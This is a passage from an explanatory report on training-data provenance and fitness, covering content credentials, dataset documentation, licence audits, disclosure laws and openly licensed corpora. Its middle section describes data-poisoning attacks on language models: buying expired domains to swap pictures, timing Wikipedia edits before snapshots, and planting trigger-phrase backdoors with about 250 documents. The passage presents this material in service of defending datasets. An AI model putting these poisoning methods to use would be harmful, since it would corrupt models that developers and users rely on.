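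Conversely, a filter that reads only the newest manifest can let through an AI-generated picture that a person has retouched. In the white paper's example, that manifest contains only the value for human edits, and the AI origin is in the older manifest of the picture that the person opened. Users can also tell some programs not to copy older manifests, in which case the origin may be lost altogether.

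Even a careful filter is more reliable when it marks an image as synthetic than when it passes one as real. Few people have a reason to declare a real photograph synthetic, apart from someone trying to discredit it, so a declaration is fairly good evidence that an image is synthetic. The lack of one is weak evidence that an image is real, because a screenshot of a generated picture has no credential. Photographing a screen that shows such a picture could even produce a valid credential with the camera value, which would accurately describe how the new file was made. A builder who needs to exclude undeclared synthetic media will also have to use other methods, such as detection software or a cut-off date before image generators became common.

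### Permission for training

An extension to the standard lets a manifest contain an assertion that marks a file's use in AI training as allowed, constrained or not allowed. The assertion can apply to generative models, other models or both. In its machine-learning guidance, C2PA suggests that AI developers use the assertion to stop others from training on their models' outputs. Photographers can also use it for their pictures.

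The assertion is useful to a corpus builder because it travels with the file. A website's instructions to crawlers apply only to pages on that site, so they do not cover a copy of the picture elsewhere. But software can remove a credential as easily as any other metadata, and the refusal disappears with it. A builder who excludes only files marked "not allowed" will accept the stripped copy, while one who accepts only files marked "allowed" will reject it but also exclude every picture whose owner never made a choice.

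A valid signature does not show that the person who chose the setting owned the picture. Someone could download a photograph, attach a new credential and mark it as allowed for training, so builders who need legal permission still have to find out who holds the rights.

### A corpus of credentialed files only

A builder might respond to some of these difficulties by admitting only pictures with a trusted credential. Every picture would then have a signed history, but the selection would depend on who attaches credentials and whose credentials survive.

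Suppose a developer wants a model to recognise medicine boxes in Nigerian pharmacies and finds a million pictures online. Drug companies' marketing departments made 100,000 of them, and 20% of those still have credentials. Customers and pharmacists took the other 900,000, mostly on older phones, and only 0.5% of those have credentials. If the developer keeps only credentialed pictures, 20,000 marketing pictures and 4,500 others remain, which raises the share of marketing pictures from 10% to 82%. The training set will contain many clean boxes on white backgrounds and few crumpled ones under a shop's strip light, even if every credential is valid and every assertion is true.

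It is hard to establish what share of pictures on the web have credentials, or what share keep them after an upload. C2PA began testing products for conformity in June 2025, and it reports in its deployment guidance that 54 products from 31 companies had passed by 14 May 2026. More than 120 other companies had expressed interest. This count doesn't measure either share, and it includes products that only read credentials while leaving out untested products that attach them. C2PA advises publishers to avoid screenshots and re-exporting, which can strip credentials, so a picture that people have shared in those ways is less likely to have them than a copy on the publisher's own site.

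Older photographs are also less likely to have credentials. A camera from 2010 doesn't attach them, so a photograph taken with it can get one only if somebody signs it later. A national archive might do this for its whole collection, but a family is unlikely to do it for an album. A credentialed corpus would therefore tend to contain recent pictures and the holdings of well-funded institutions. It might also contain a larger share of AI-generated pictures than the web as a whole, if the companies that run image generators attach credentials automatically and most photographers don't. Filtering by source type could help to remove the generated pictures, but the corpus would still lack the photographs that nobody had signed.

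Some people with good equipment still avoid credentials because being identified would put them in danger. The core standard does not require a creator's name, but a manifest can include the time, place and device details. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, an independent review with research up to mid-2025, notes that C2PA's own harms assessment recognises a risk of human rights violations and of misuse by states. The standard allows people to redact some assertions, but that assessment warns that redacted information "may still be accessible" in some cases. C2PA's explainer gives the example of someone who films police violence and sends the video to a human rights organisation, which removes the identifying details and keeps the credential. Someone without access to such an organisation may switch credentials off, and a corpus that requires them would then exclude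 that person's footage.

C2PA's advice on files without credentials is inconsistent. The explainer says that the standard is not meant to create a two-tier system and that nobody should judge a file's trustworthiness purely by whether it has a credential. But the deployment guidance tells users to treat content with missing credentials "cautiously". Caution may be sensible for an editor deciding whether to publish a single dramatic picture, but a corpus builder who applies it as a rule to millions of files will exclude whole groups of people.

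Requiring credentials can make sense for a narrow purpose. A team building a detector of AI-generated images needs examples that it can be fairly sure came from a camera, and credentials are one way to find them. But if all the real photographs came from recent phones, the detector might learn to recognise recent phones. The team could test for this by running the detector on older photographs whose origin had been confirmed in some other way, such as scans of prints made before image generators existed.

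## Which forms of data poisoning integrity checks catch

Hashes and signatures do more to prevent poisoning than any other kind of unfitness, because a poisoner has to add or change data at some point. The attacker may want to make a model worse in general, or to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. In both cases, a hash check can reveal the poison only if somebody hashed the data before the attacker tampered with them.

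| When the poison enters | Example | Result of a later check |
|---|---|---|
| After the curator has hashed a clean copy | A stranger replaces the picture behind a listed link | The hashes differ |
| Before the curator hashes the data | A vandal edits an encyclopedia article just before the curator copies it | The hashes match |
| At an unknown time, with no trusted earlier copy | A crawler saves a page that already contains planted text | There is nothing to compare |

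### Pictures that change behind their links

Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already alter the dataset, and studied the damage. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways an outsider could get poisoned data into a dataset. Both would have worked against widely used datasets.

The first attack depends on how curators distribute large image datasets. Copies of the pictures would take up a lot of storage and could infringe copyright or privacy, so the curator publishes a list of links with captions, and each trainer downloads the pictures from the original websites. The list stays the same, but whoever controls a website can change the picture behind a link. Web addresses also expire when their owners stop paying, and anyone can then register them. Carlini and colleagues call the attack split-view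 poisoning, because the curator and the trainer see different pictures at the same link.

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" calculates that in 2023 an attacker could have gained control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures, for $60 by buying expired domains. The dataset is distributed as a list of links to pictures, with captions. To find out whether people still downloaded pictures from such old lists, the researchers registered some of the expired domains, served no pictures and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M, left the captions unchanged and trained models on it. The attack succeeded 60% of the time in making the model misclassify a picture they had chosen.

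Hashes stop this attack when the curator publishes a hash of each picture as collected and the trainer discards any download that doesn't match. When Carlini and colleagues examined ten datasets, only two small collections of faces came with such hashes, and most of the popular download programs for those two ignored them. LAION-5B's hashes covered the links and captions, so they would not have changed if someone had replaced a picture. After the researchers warned the curators, six datasets added hashes of the pictures, and the most popular download program gained an option to check them.

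The curator has to compute the hashes early. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release 0.1% of its pictures were already on expired domains that anyone could have bought for less than $1,000 in total. If a curator downloads the pictures again to add hashes to an old list, the hashes will match whatever the links now return, including an attacker's replacements.

Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had carried out the attack. They searched Conceptual Captions 3M, a 2018 collection of captioned web pictures, for addresses that had new owners and now served different pictures. They found one, whose new owner served an advertisement in response to every request. A trainer who downloaded from that address would have paired the advertisement with captions written for other pictures, so checking hashes also removes some mislabelled data that nobody intended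 as poison.

### What strict checking discards

Carlini and colleagues also measured how much data strict checking would discard. They compared their copy of the original pictures from Conceptual Captions 3M with a fresh download in 2023. Of 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million still matched their hashes. A strict check would discard 1.8 million of the available pictures, or 62%, and leave a third of the original dataset. Few of the discarded pictures are likely to be poisoned, since ordinary resizing or re-saving also changes the hash.

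The files that still pass the check are those nobody altered for five years, and they are probably not a random third of the collection. Images on an abandoned blog that has stayed on the same server since 2018 would pass, but a newspaper's old pictures would fail if its software had converted them to a newer format. Carlini and colleagues report only the totals, which don't show how large the bias is. In principle, every file on a subject that made up two-thirds of the original collection could be gone.

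A curator could easily measure much of the bias, because the list still contains a caption for every link. If the word "phone" appeared in 4% of all captions but only 1% of those whose pictures passed, the check would have removed pictures of phones disproportionately. The curator could then look for replacements, or decide that the protection was not worth the loss. A curator with the legal right to host copies can avoid this choice by distributing the pictures along with their hashes.

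A perceptual hash is a fingerprint of how a picture looks. COYO-700M came with perceptual hashes, which would let a trainer keep many pictures with harmless changes. However, an attacker can adjust a poisoned picture until its perceptual hash matches that of the original.

In their May 2025 guidance, the NSA and its partner agencies recommend that curators periodically download the listed data again and examine whatever has changed. A curator could then publish new hashes for the harmless changes and recover most of the 1.8 million pictures. But a person or program would have to judge each changed picture by its content, and any poisoned picture approved by mistake would receive a valid hash.

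### Edits made just before a snapshot

The second attack that Carlini and colleagues describe, which they call frontrunning, poisons the data before anyone computes a hash. Wikipedia doesn't allow crawlers to copy its live site, so trainers use the snapshots it publishes twice a month. Volunteers undo much of the vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot preserves whatever an article contained when the software copied it. An attacker who can predict that moment can edit the article shortly beforehand.

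Suppose a vandal doubles the dose in a Wikipedia article on a malaria drug at 9:58, the software copies the article into a snapshot at 10:00, and a volunteer restores the correct dose at 10:05. If Wikipedia signs the snapshot, the wrong dose will pass every later integrity check because the error was there before signing. A provenance record that gives Wikipedia as the source will also be true.

Carlini and colleagues studied past edits and snapshots of English Wikipedia, without editing anything themselves, and estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of its articles. They add that account blocks and limits on the rate of editing would probably keep a real attacker below that figure, but they also assumed only one attempt per article. The agencies repeat the 6.5% in their guidance without mentioning the blocks or rate limits. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier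 to poison than the English one, and the median estimate across the editions studied was 8.2%. Corpora in those languages also tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia.

The remedies change when the copying happens. If the software copied articles in random order over 24 hours, an attacker could no longer tell when to strike. Volunteers take about 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so an edit made at a random time would miss the snapshot in roughly 90% of cases:

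$$1 - \frac{2.5}{24} \approx 0.9$$

Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply the corrections that trusted moderators made in the meantime. Carlini and colleagues estimate that extending the hold from five minutes to a day would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%. The share caught would be lower if the attacker kept restoring the edit from new accounts. The hold would help only if Wikipedia signed the snapshot after it ended.

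### Crawls with no trusted original

An organisation such as Common Crawl can hash every page it saves, but the hashes don't reveal whether a page was already poisoned when the crawler arrived. If a dataset is a list of image links, the curator's first download can serve as the original to compare later downloads with. A crawled page has no such original, and because websites often change their pages for legitimate reasons, a difference from last month's version is weak evidence of poisoning.

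Carlini and colleagues suggest relying on agreement between websites, for example by accepting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many sites. An attacker would then have to poison many sites, but the rule would also favour whatever people copy most. Applied to text, it could reject a clinic's only page in Yoruba and accept a rumour that hundreds of sites had repeated.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much text planted in public comment sections would reach a finished corpus. They inserted the text into stored copies of crawled pages, not live websites, and ran the copies through the filters of Dolma 3, an openly documented corpus. They estimated that a planted comment would get through on about 0.13% of all crawled pages. For comparison, Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents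 in Dolma 3. Companies with private crawlers and filters may get different results.

Provenance could help here if it were detailed enough. A record that names a hospital's website as a page's source is true even if a stranger wrote a paragraph of that page in the comments. Graf and colleagues propose that developers handle comments separately from the main text, or give less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in. They also suggest comparing versions of a page from successive crawls and flagging those with new comments. Stored hashes would speed up that comparison by showing which pages had not changed.

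### How few documents a backdoor needs

An attacker who poisons the data before it is signed may need very little text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were not enough, but with 250 the backdoor worked at every model size, even though the largest model trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

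So small a share is very hard to find by reading a sample. If the documents in that model's corpus averaged 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there would be about 260 million of them, and about one in a million would be poisoned. The chance that a random sample of $n$ documents contains at least one poisoned document is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{250}{260{,}000{,}000}\right)^n$$

An auditor who read 10,000 documents would have a 1% chance of seeing one, and would need to read about 3.1 million to raise the chance to 95%.

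Auditors can also use software to search for suspicious records, with mixed results so far. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for captioned pictures that suppressed many different attacks across 19 test configurations, but it also removed records from datasets that contained no poison. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a test of several existing filters on 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 clean ones. Most configurations found none of the poisoned examples, and the most promising missed more than half.

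Examining records one at a time may be the wrong approach for some attacks. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) studied fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on a smaller dataset. They found that a few poisoned examples could fail to plant a backdoor when used alone, but plant it reliably when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. A team could therefore test a signed dataset, find no backdoor, combine it with a second, clean signed dataset, and end up with a backdoored model even though both signatures were valid.

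The 250-document result has limits. Souly and colleagues tested simple backdoors and didn't examine whether these would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They also tried a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German, and more training on clean data gradually weakened it. Anthropic, which took part in the study, says in its own account that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours. It also points out that an attacker's main difficulty is getting documents into the corpus, and that defenders can inspect the data after the attacker has chosen the poisoned documents. The poisoned documents in the study contained long runs of random text, which some data processing would destroy. Graf and colleagues found that having a model rewrite the corpus removed this kind of poison but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims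 they had planted in ordinary prose.

Later work has partly answered whether poisoning survives further training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that a backdoor could survive clean later training in models of up to 4 billion parameters, though it was much weaker with only 2,500 poisoned documents. The backdoor was more effective in larger models. Graf and colleagues found the opposite when they planted preferences for one company over another. In their largest model, later training cut the effect from about 19 percentage points to under 3. The two studies used different kinds of poison and measured different behaviours, so they don't establish whether larger models are generally more or less vulnerable.

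The number of poisoned documents also matters less when the harm is a general loss of quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share $\varepsilon$ of the training text and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The relative loss approximately followed

$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

where $C$ and $a$ depended on the size of the model and how long it had trained. Under this formula, the same number of bad documents does less damage in a larger corpus. A statement that fewer than 2% of records are corrupt is therefore useful evidence about general quality, but it says almost nothing about backdoors, since 250 documents are far below 2% of any large corpus.

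### The joint guidance of May 2025

The agencies mostly recommend a suitable remedy for each problem. They recommend hashes for lists of links, and review and randomised or slower copying for snapshots, as Carlini and colleagues had proposed. They advise organisations that can't examine web crawls properly not to use them until better safeguards exist. For statistical bias, they recommend regular audits and representative data, and don't suggest that a hash would help.

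The guidance places statistical bias in a chapter on "maliciously modified data", although a corpus can lack Yoruba text without anyone having modified it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025) is clearer, listing low-quality or biased data as a separate risk and marking it "not an intentional attack".

The agencies are less careful about provenance. They recommend "provenance verification mechanisms" against false information, to help ensure that "only accurate and reliable data is used". Their list of methods includes fact-checking, comparison with other sources, provenance tracking and content credentials. Fact-checking can reveal a wrong dose, but it examines a page's content, not its origin. An organisation that adopted only tracking and credentials could believe it had followed the advice, and would still accept the vandalised malaria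 article. Elsewhere in the document, the agencies quote a warning that credentials alone don't show whether content is true.

The agencies also ask curators to certify, to the best of their ability, that a dataset contains no malicious or inaccurate material when they publish it. The curator of a small medical dataset might be able to check every record before signing this. The curator of a web corpus can at most describe the filters and how well they performed in tests. The agencies also request this information, which would be more useful to a trainer than a promise nobody could verify.

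Later research casts doubt on one recommendation. The agencies suggest adding clean data to "outnumber" a small amount of poison so that the model "forgets" it. Five months later, Souly and colleagues reported that raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 in a fine-tuning experiment had little effect on a backdoor when they mixed the poison in at random. In Clarke and colleagues' experiments, clean examples of the same task and format made the backdoor more reliable.

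## Provenance records and dataset documentation: accuracy and use

Suppose a curator publishes 50,000 labelled photographs of medicine boxes. According to the provenance record, a pharmacy chain in Lagos took the pictures in 2025, licensed them for any use and paid pharmacists to type the labels. In fact, students typed the labels. If the curator signs the record, the signature will be valid even though the statement about the pharmacists is false. Another curator might publish a true record without signing it.

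A trainer can check some of this by counting the photographs and writing to the chain about the licence. But only the curator and the students know who typed the labels, which matters most to the labels' accuracy. Meiklejohn and colleagues describe the same weakness in model cards, the descriptions that publishers attach to their models. Users have to trust a card because nothing stops the publisher from lying. They consider the standard formats for describing datasets useful for communication but not for verification.

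### What the main formats cover

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets in 2018, modelled on the sheets that come with electronic components. A dataset's creators answer several dozen questions in prose. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) lists the topics as motivation, composition, collection, processing, uses, distribution and maintenance. Emily Bender and Batya Friedman's data statements for language data, also from 2018, cover who was speaking, in what variety of the language and in what situation. In 2022, Google researchers introduced data cards, which present similar information in short blocks for readers with different levels of expertise.

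Croissant, a format that the industry consortium MLCommons launched in 2024, is mainly meant to be read by software. A Croissant file describes a dataset's creator, licence, files and columns in a fixed vocabulary, so that a program can load the data and a search engine can find them. In the same year, the Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, published its provenance standards for data that businesses buy and exchange.

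| Format | Who completes it | Fields on origin | Fields on fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheets | The dataset's creators | Who created and funded it, how they collected the records | Intended and unsuitable uses, missing information, known errors |
| Data statements | The creators of a language dataset | Speakers, language variety, situation | Reasons for choosing the texts, annotators' backgrounds |
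| Data cards | The creators | Sources, methods of collection | Intended uses, limitations, labelling methods |
| Croissant | The hosting site and the publisher | Creator, licence, location and hash of each file | In an optional extension: use cases, biases, limitations, labelling procedure |
| Data & Trust Alliance standards | The organisation that supplies the data | Issuer, earlier sources, dates, places, licence, consent | Intended use |

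Some fields record origin and also help developers judge fitness. A speaker's home region, for example, matters to a developer who needs the Yoruba of Ibadan. The instructions to annotators can be just as informative. If the curator told them to write "paracetamol" whenever a box was hard to read, that instruction would explain a group of wrong labels that no hash or licence field could reveal.

The fields that software can fill in are usually the most reliable, but they have little to do with fitness. For example, software on a hosting site can compute a dataset's size and file hashes but can't determine which pharmacies refused to take part.

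People often leave out the other fields. Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, examined 7,433 dataset cards, the descriptions that accompany datasets on Hugging Face. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had a card with every recommended section filled in, compared with 7.9% of datasets with no downloads. The section on considerations for using the data, which is meant to cover biases and limitations, made up the smallest share of the text.

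### An audit of licence records

A licence should be one of the easier fields to get right, because creators often state it in public. Mahari and colleagues checked the licences of 1,858 datasets in 44 popular collections that developers use to fine-tune language models. They gathered the licences listed on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, a catalogue of research. An annotator then searched for a licence that the creators had given to the data rather than to the accompanying code. The team sorted the licences by whether they allowed commercial use, and used the strictest where a dataset had several.

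| Site | No licence listed | Agreed with the audit | Counted as too permissive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 43% | 29% |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 35% | 27% |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 54% | 16% |

After the auditors did their own search, only 31% of the datasets still lacked a licence, so more than half of the missing licence entries on each site were avoidable.

The last column includes datasets with a restrictive licence that the site didn't list. These account for 374 of GitHub's 544 cases. The Hugging Face counts show more clearly how often a listed licence was wrong. The site listed a licence for 569 datasets, and the licence category agreed with the audit for only 260. Of the rest, the auditors found no licence for the data in 175 cases, a stricter licence in 124, and a looser one in 10. Mahari and colleagues think that contributors often mistook the code's licence for the data's.

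The audit measured agreement with what the creators had stated. It didn't test whether they had the right to license the text, and many had only compiled other people's writing. The auditors also treated OpenAI's terms of use as a non-commercial licence, although lawyers dispute whether those terms bind people who didn't generate the text. The figures are from 2023 and may no longer describe these sites, but people still rely on them. *Tiny model, full provenance* (Nierbeck and Goodyear, November 2026) cited the audit's headline rate of missing licences as a reason for building a new provenance tool.

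Records of sources were also poor. Volunteers had to read about 500 papers to find out where the text in these collections came from, and for 7% of the datasets they could establish only that it came from unnamed web pages. When someone merges datasets into a new collection, users tend to cite the collection and lose sight of what went into it. This can affect the data's fitness as well as its legality. As MIT's *Transparency is often lacking in datasets used to train large language models* (2024) points out, a developer who relies on a wrong description may train a model on data not designed for the model's task.

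### What disclosure laws have produced

California and the European Union now require some documentation of training data. Under California's AB 2013, in effect since 1 January 2026, developers of generative AI must publish a "high-level summary" of their training data in twelve categories. Most of these concern origin and rights, such as who owns the data and whether it includes copyrighted or personal material. Two are closer to fitness, since they require the developer to describe how the datasets further the system's intended purpose, and what cleaning it did and why.

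The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. According to Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, the duty took effect on 2 August 2025, after the AI Office released a template for the summaries in July. Providers name large public datasets and the web domains they took the most content from, and describe licensed, user and synthetic data more generally. A list of domains could show that a provider had crawled a Nigerian news site, but not how many of the site's pages remained after filtering.

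Companies have published very little detail. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) describes OpenAI's Californian disclosure, which lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* quotes similar wording from Mistral and Google. Mistral lists the same first three categories and conversations with its own products. Google's list is nearly the same, with crawled pages as a separate item. These descriptions would fit almost any large language model. A novelist can't learn from them whether a company used her book, or a hospital in Ibadan whether the corpus contains any Yoruba. Maynard, who has been collecting the EU summaries, calls the template "deliberately modest" and finds the summaries more informative about the regulation than about the models.

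xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is challenging even these requirements in court. It argues that AB 2013 breaches the First Amendment by forcing the company to speak, and the Fifth by taking its trade secrets. A federal court in California ruled against xAI in March 2026, and according to Orr, the company was appealing in October. In Tech Policy Press' *What Data Was Your AI Trained On*, advocates who filed a brief in the case warn that any attempt by Congress to require more transparency would probably face the same challenge.

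A victory for California would settle only whether the state can demand the summaries. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares such rules with nutrition labels on food and identifies several ways they can fail. The required information may not serve the law's purpose, regulators may not enforce the law, and even an accurate disclosure may not change anything. AB 2013 may have the first problem if its purpose is to help people judge quality, because a developer could truthfully complete all twelve categories without measuring any error rates.

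Orr makes a more basic objection, that even a detailed list of contents would leave out the reasons behind a dataset. He argues that developers work by trial and error and usually write the documentation afterwards, as a tidy account in which each step seems to follow from the last. Readers can't see that the developers had other options, so they can't contest the choice. His example is web crawlers. AI companies don't disclose how their own crawlers find pages or decide which to save first, although research suggests that such rules can favour older, well-linked English-language pages from institutions. A company could truthfully describe its source as "publicly available web pages" whatever rule its crawler followed.

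The reasons for including or excluding data matter most when someone wants a decision changed. If Yoruba is missing from a dataset because a language identifier mistook it for another language, the developer can fix the software, but if a manager judged it unprofitable, someone has to persuade the manager. Finding the gap requires only knowing what the dataset contains, and companies have published far too little even for that. A law that required reasons might also lead to tidy rationalizations, since developers would again be writing them afterwards. Developers could partly address this by recording decisions as they make them and putting a hash of each entry in a public log. An auditor could then confirm that a reason was recorded before the results came in, but not that it was the real reason.

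### Choosing text by its licence

A developer might still prefer data with a well-documented origin, hoping that it is also better data. The Common Pile offers a test of this idea for one part of a provenance record, the licence. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, all of it in the public domain or licensed for anyone to use, change and share.

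They took more care over licences than most curators. They excluded several existing collections because people often repost copyrighted work under a licence they had no right to grant, a practice known as licence laundering. They also disregarded the open licences on large web corpora such as FineWeb, which cover the collection but not the pages in it. To find openly licensed web pages, they searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for Creative Commons notices. A page with one openly licensed photograph would match even if its text were copyrighted, so they checked the 1,000 largest domains by hand and kept only those that openly licensed all their content. For transcripts of speech, they picked more than 2,000 YouTube channels by hand. They warn that some unlicensed text may still have got in, such as passages from copyrighted books in government reports.

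Kandpal and colleagues still had to find out which text was good for training. Filtering and removing duplicates reduced the collection from 7.6 terabytes to 1.8, mostly by removing computer code. They then trained a small model on each of the larger sources and found that a source's size was a poor guide to its quality. Patents made up 36% of the filtered text, but their wording is repetitive and unlike ordinary language, so the final mixture used only a quarter of them. Patents supplied about 4% of the training text, while a collection of scientific papers, repeated six times, supplied 27%. Both sources had well-documented licences, so the researchers had to rely on test results to decide how much of each to use.

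To compare the result with other corpora, they trained identical models of 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each corpus. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four of the seven tests. MMLU contains exam questions, ARC contains school science questions, and HellaSwag and PIQA test common sense about everyday situations and physical objects, respectively.

| Training text | Openly licensed | MMLU | ARC | HellaSwag | PIQA |
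|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL3M | Yes | 26.3 | 31.8 | 29.9 | 58.2 |
| Open License Corpus | Mostly | 27.5 | 33.1 | 33.8 | 59.4 |
| Common Corpus | Mostly | 27.0 | 34.2 | 33.6 | 61.0 |
| Common Pile, filtered | Yes | 29.5 | 38.0 | 39.9 | 65.8 |
| OSCAR | No | 27.6 | 35.4 | 40.8 | 69.7 |
| FineWeb | No | 29.1 | 38.0 | 48.2 | 73.4 |

The MMLU scores mean little, because guessing would give 25%. Averaged over all seven tests, the filtered Common Pile was about level with OSCAR, a lightly filtered web corpus, and roughly three points behind FineWeb. The first four corpora, whose curators all selected text by licence, differed more from one another than the best of them differed from FineWeb. Part of that spread reflects the choice of tests. Common Corpus contains much less English than the Common Pile, and a low score in English doesn't show that it is a poor corpus for speakers of its other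 languages.

The largest gaps were on HellaSwag and PIQA. Kandpal and colleagues cite research showing that HellaSwag scores depend heavily on text such as personal blogs, tutorials, and pages about hobbies and sport. The Common Pile contains little of this, probably because few people who write such pages attach an open licence. Selecting text by licence therefore also changes which subjects a corpus covers.

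Mahari and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning data. Datasets that allowed commercial use covered an average of 1.7 kinds of task, compared with 3.4 for those that didn't, and the restricted datasets included much of the creative writing and brainstorming. Many of the restricted datasets were AI-generated, however, so avoiding them would remove a good deal of synthetic text as well as reduce variety.

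Kandpal and colleagues also trained a larger model, Comma, with seven billion parameters, on one trillion tokens. It averaged 54.7 over eleven tests. The five models they compared it with, which other developers had trained on similar amounts of unlicensed text, averaged 54.5 at most. Comma's lead came from the two coding tests. On the other nine it averaged 58.9, about a point below four of the other models. This comparison is looser than the first because the models also differed in design and training. A second version of Comma, trained on two trillion tokens, averaged 57.4, ahead of Llama 2 (55.8) but behind DeepSeekLLM (58.8).

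The licence requirement is more limiting at larger scales. To reach one trillion tokens, the team had to repeat many sources six times, and in the second version some appeared up to 16 times. Qwen3 8B, a model of similar size, was trained on 36 trillion tokens and averaged 71.3. Kandpal and colleagues caution that nobody can fairly compare models with such different budgets, and the gap in scores doesn't show how much a larger openly licensed corpus would help. The Common Pile is also mainly English, and filters removed text in other languages from many of its sources, so it would be of little use to the developer of a Yoruba assistant.

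### Complete records with Apache Sourcelume

Kandpal and colleagues documented the sources of a corpus. Apache Sourcelume is an attempt to document what went into a model in a machine-readable form. In August 2026, it became a full project of the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts open-source software. According to the foundation's *The Apache® Software Foundation Announces New Top-Level Projects* (2026), Sourcelume adds signing and a public registry to existing ways of describing datasets.

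Jamie Goodyear, who chairs the Sourcelume project, told MyChesCo's *Apache Projects Advance as AI, Streaming Demands Grow* that with the signature, "anyone downstream can verify who said it and that it hasn't changed". Nierbeck and Goodyear add that Sourcelume doesn't decide whether a claim about a licence is true. They aim to publish claims in a common format and at a permanent address, where other people can compare and test them.

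Sourcelume uses separate record types for datasets and models. A model's record refers to each dataset by its identifier and gives the number of tokens and the share of training that came from it. The developer marks the disclosure as complete, partial or undisclosed, so "complete" is the developer's own claim about its list. Users learn little about the data from "undisclosed", but they can distinguish a deliberate refusal from a form that nobody filled in.

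The project has not yet shown how well this works for a large model. The developers tested the dataset format by describing a Danish training corpus, DFM Mímir, and checking each entry against tables in the producer's report. This can catch copying mistakes, but any error in the report would pass into the record. For the model format, they provide a demonstration in which users can watch the software create a record for a model the developers call tiny. It is much easier to account for every document in a small corpus than for billions of crawled pages, many of which quote or copy other pages.

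OpenWALDO is trying to build a large corpus of licensed text with a full provenance history, according to *Rocky Linux Founder Gregory Kurtzer Launches OpenWALDO*. It plans to offer the corpus as a base for other developers, who could add their own private data. A model trained on both would have a complete public history only if its developer also documented the private data.

### Finding faults, tracing models and withdrawing data

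The best argument for documentation is that when curators publish data with an account of its origin, other people can find mistakes the curators missed. This holds even if some of the records are false. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) reports that the company Truffle Security searched every public dataset on Hugging Face and found 221,303 working passwords, keys and other credentials in 6,003 of them. The search needed only access to the files, which outsiders don't have for a company's private corpus. Records become useful afterwards, when someone has to work out who should cancel each key and which models may have learned it.

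Researchers who can't access a model's training data have to study substitutes. Hugging Face's *Training Data Transparency in AI* gives the example of the *Washington Post*, which analysed C4, a public web corpus, because it couldn't examine ChatGPT's training data. Such a study can reveal problems common to web text, but not whether OpenAI had already fixed them in ChatGPT's data.

Documentation also exposes curators to lawsuits, because copyright owners can use a list of sources to work out whom to sue. Baack, Biderman and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* that developers commonly cite this threat as a reason for disclosing less. The Pile, an earlier open corpus, faced copyright takedown demands. Open licences reduce the risk, which is one reason Kandpal and colleagues could release the data, code and training mixture for the Common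 Pile together. Outsiders can therefore look for faults in the dataset directly, regardless of how models trained on it score on HellaSwag.

Suppose a hospital publishes a dataset of medical notes and later discovers patients' names in it. If developers have registered their models with Sourcelume, the hospital can search for every record that includes the dataset's identifier and warn the developers of those models. The developers can then compare hashes to see whether they used the affected version. A model with a partial record may also have been trained on the notes, and its developer would have to check privately. Developers can then retrain or restrict the models that were trained on the notes.

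Withdrawing individual documents requires document-level records. If an author shows that somebody uploaded her books under a false open licence, a curator who recorded the source of each document can find everything from that uploader and leave it out of the next version. Kandpal and colleagues point out that Common Corpus lacks complete licence information for individual documents from some of its sources. A curator who had to remove everything under a particular licence would first have to work out again which documents it covered.

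## Representativeness: who and what the corpus leaves out

Even a complete and accurate list of a corpus's sources describes only what is in the corpus. To judge representativeness, an auditor also needs a description of the target population, which is everything the curator wants the corpus to represent. For the Yoruba medical assistant, that might be all the health questions its users will ask. Most people ask a nurse or a relative such questions and never publish them, so the auditor would have to learn about them from something other than a list of web pages.

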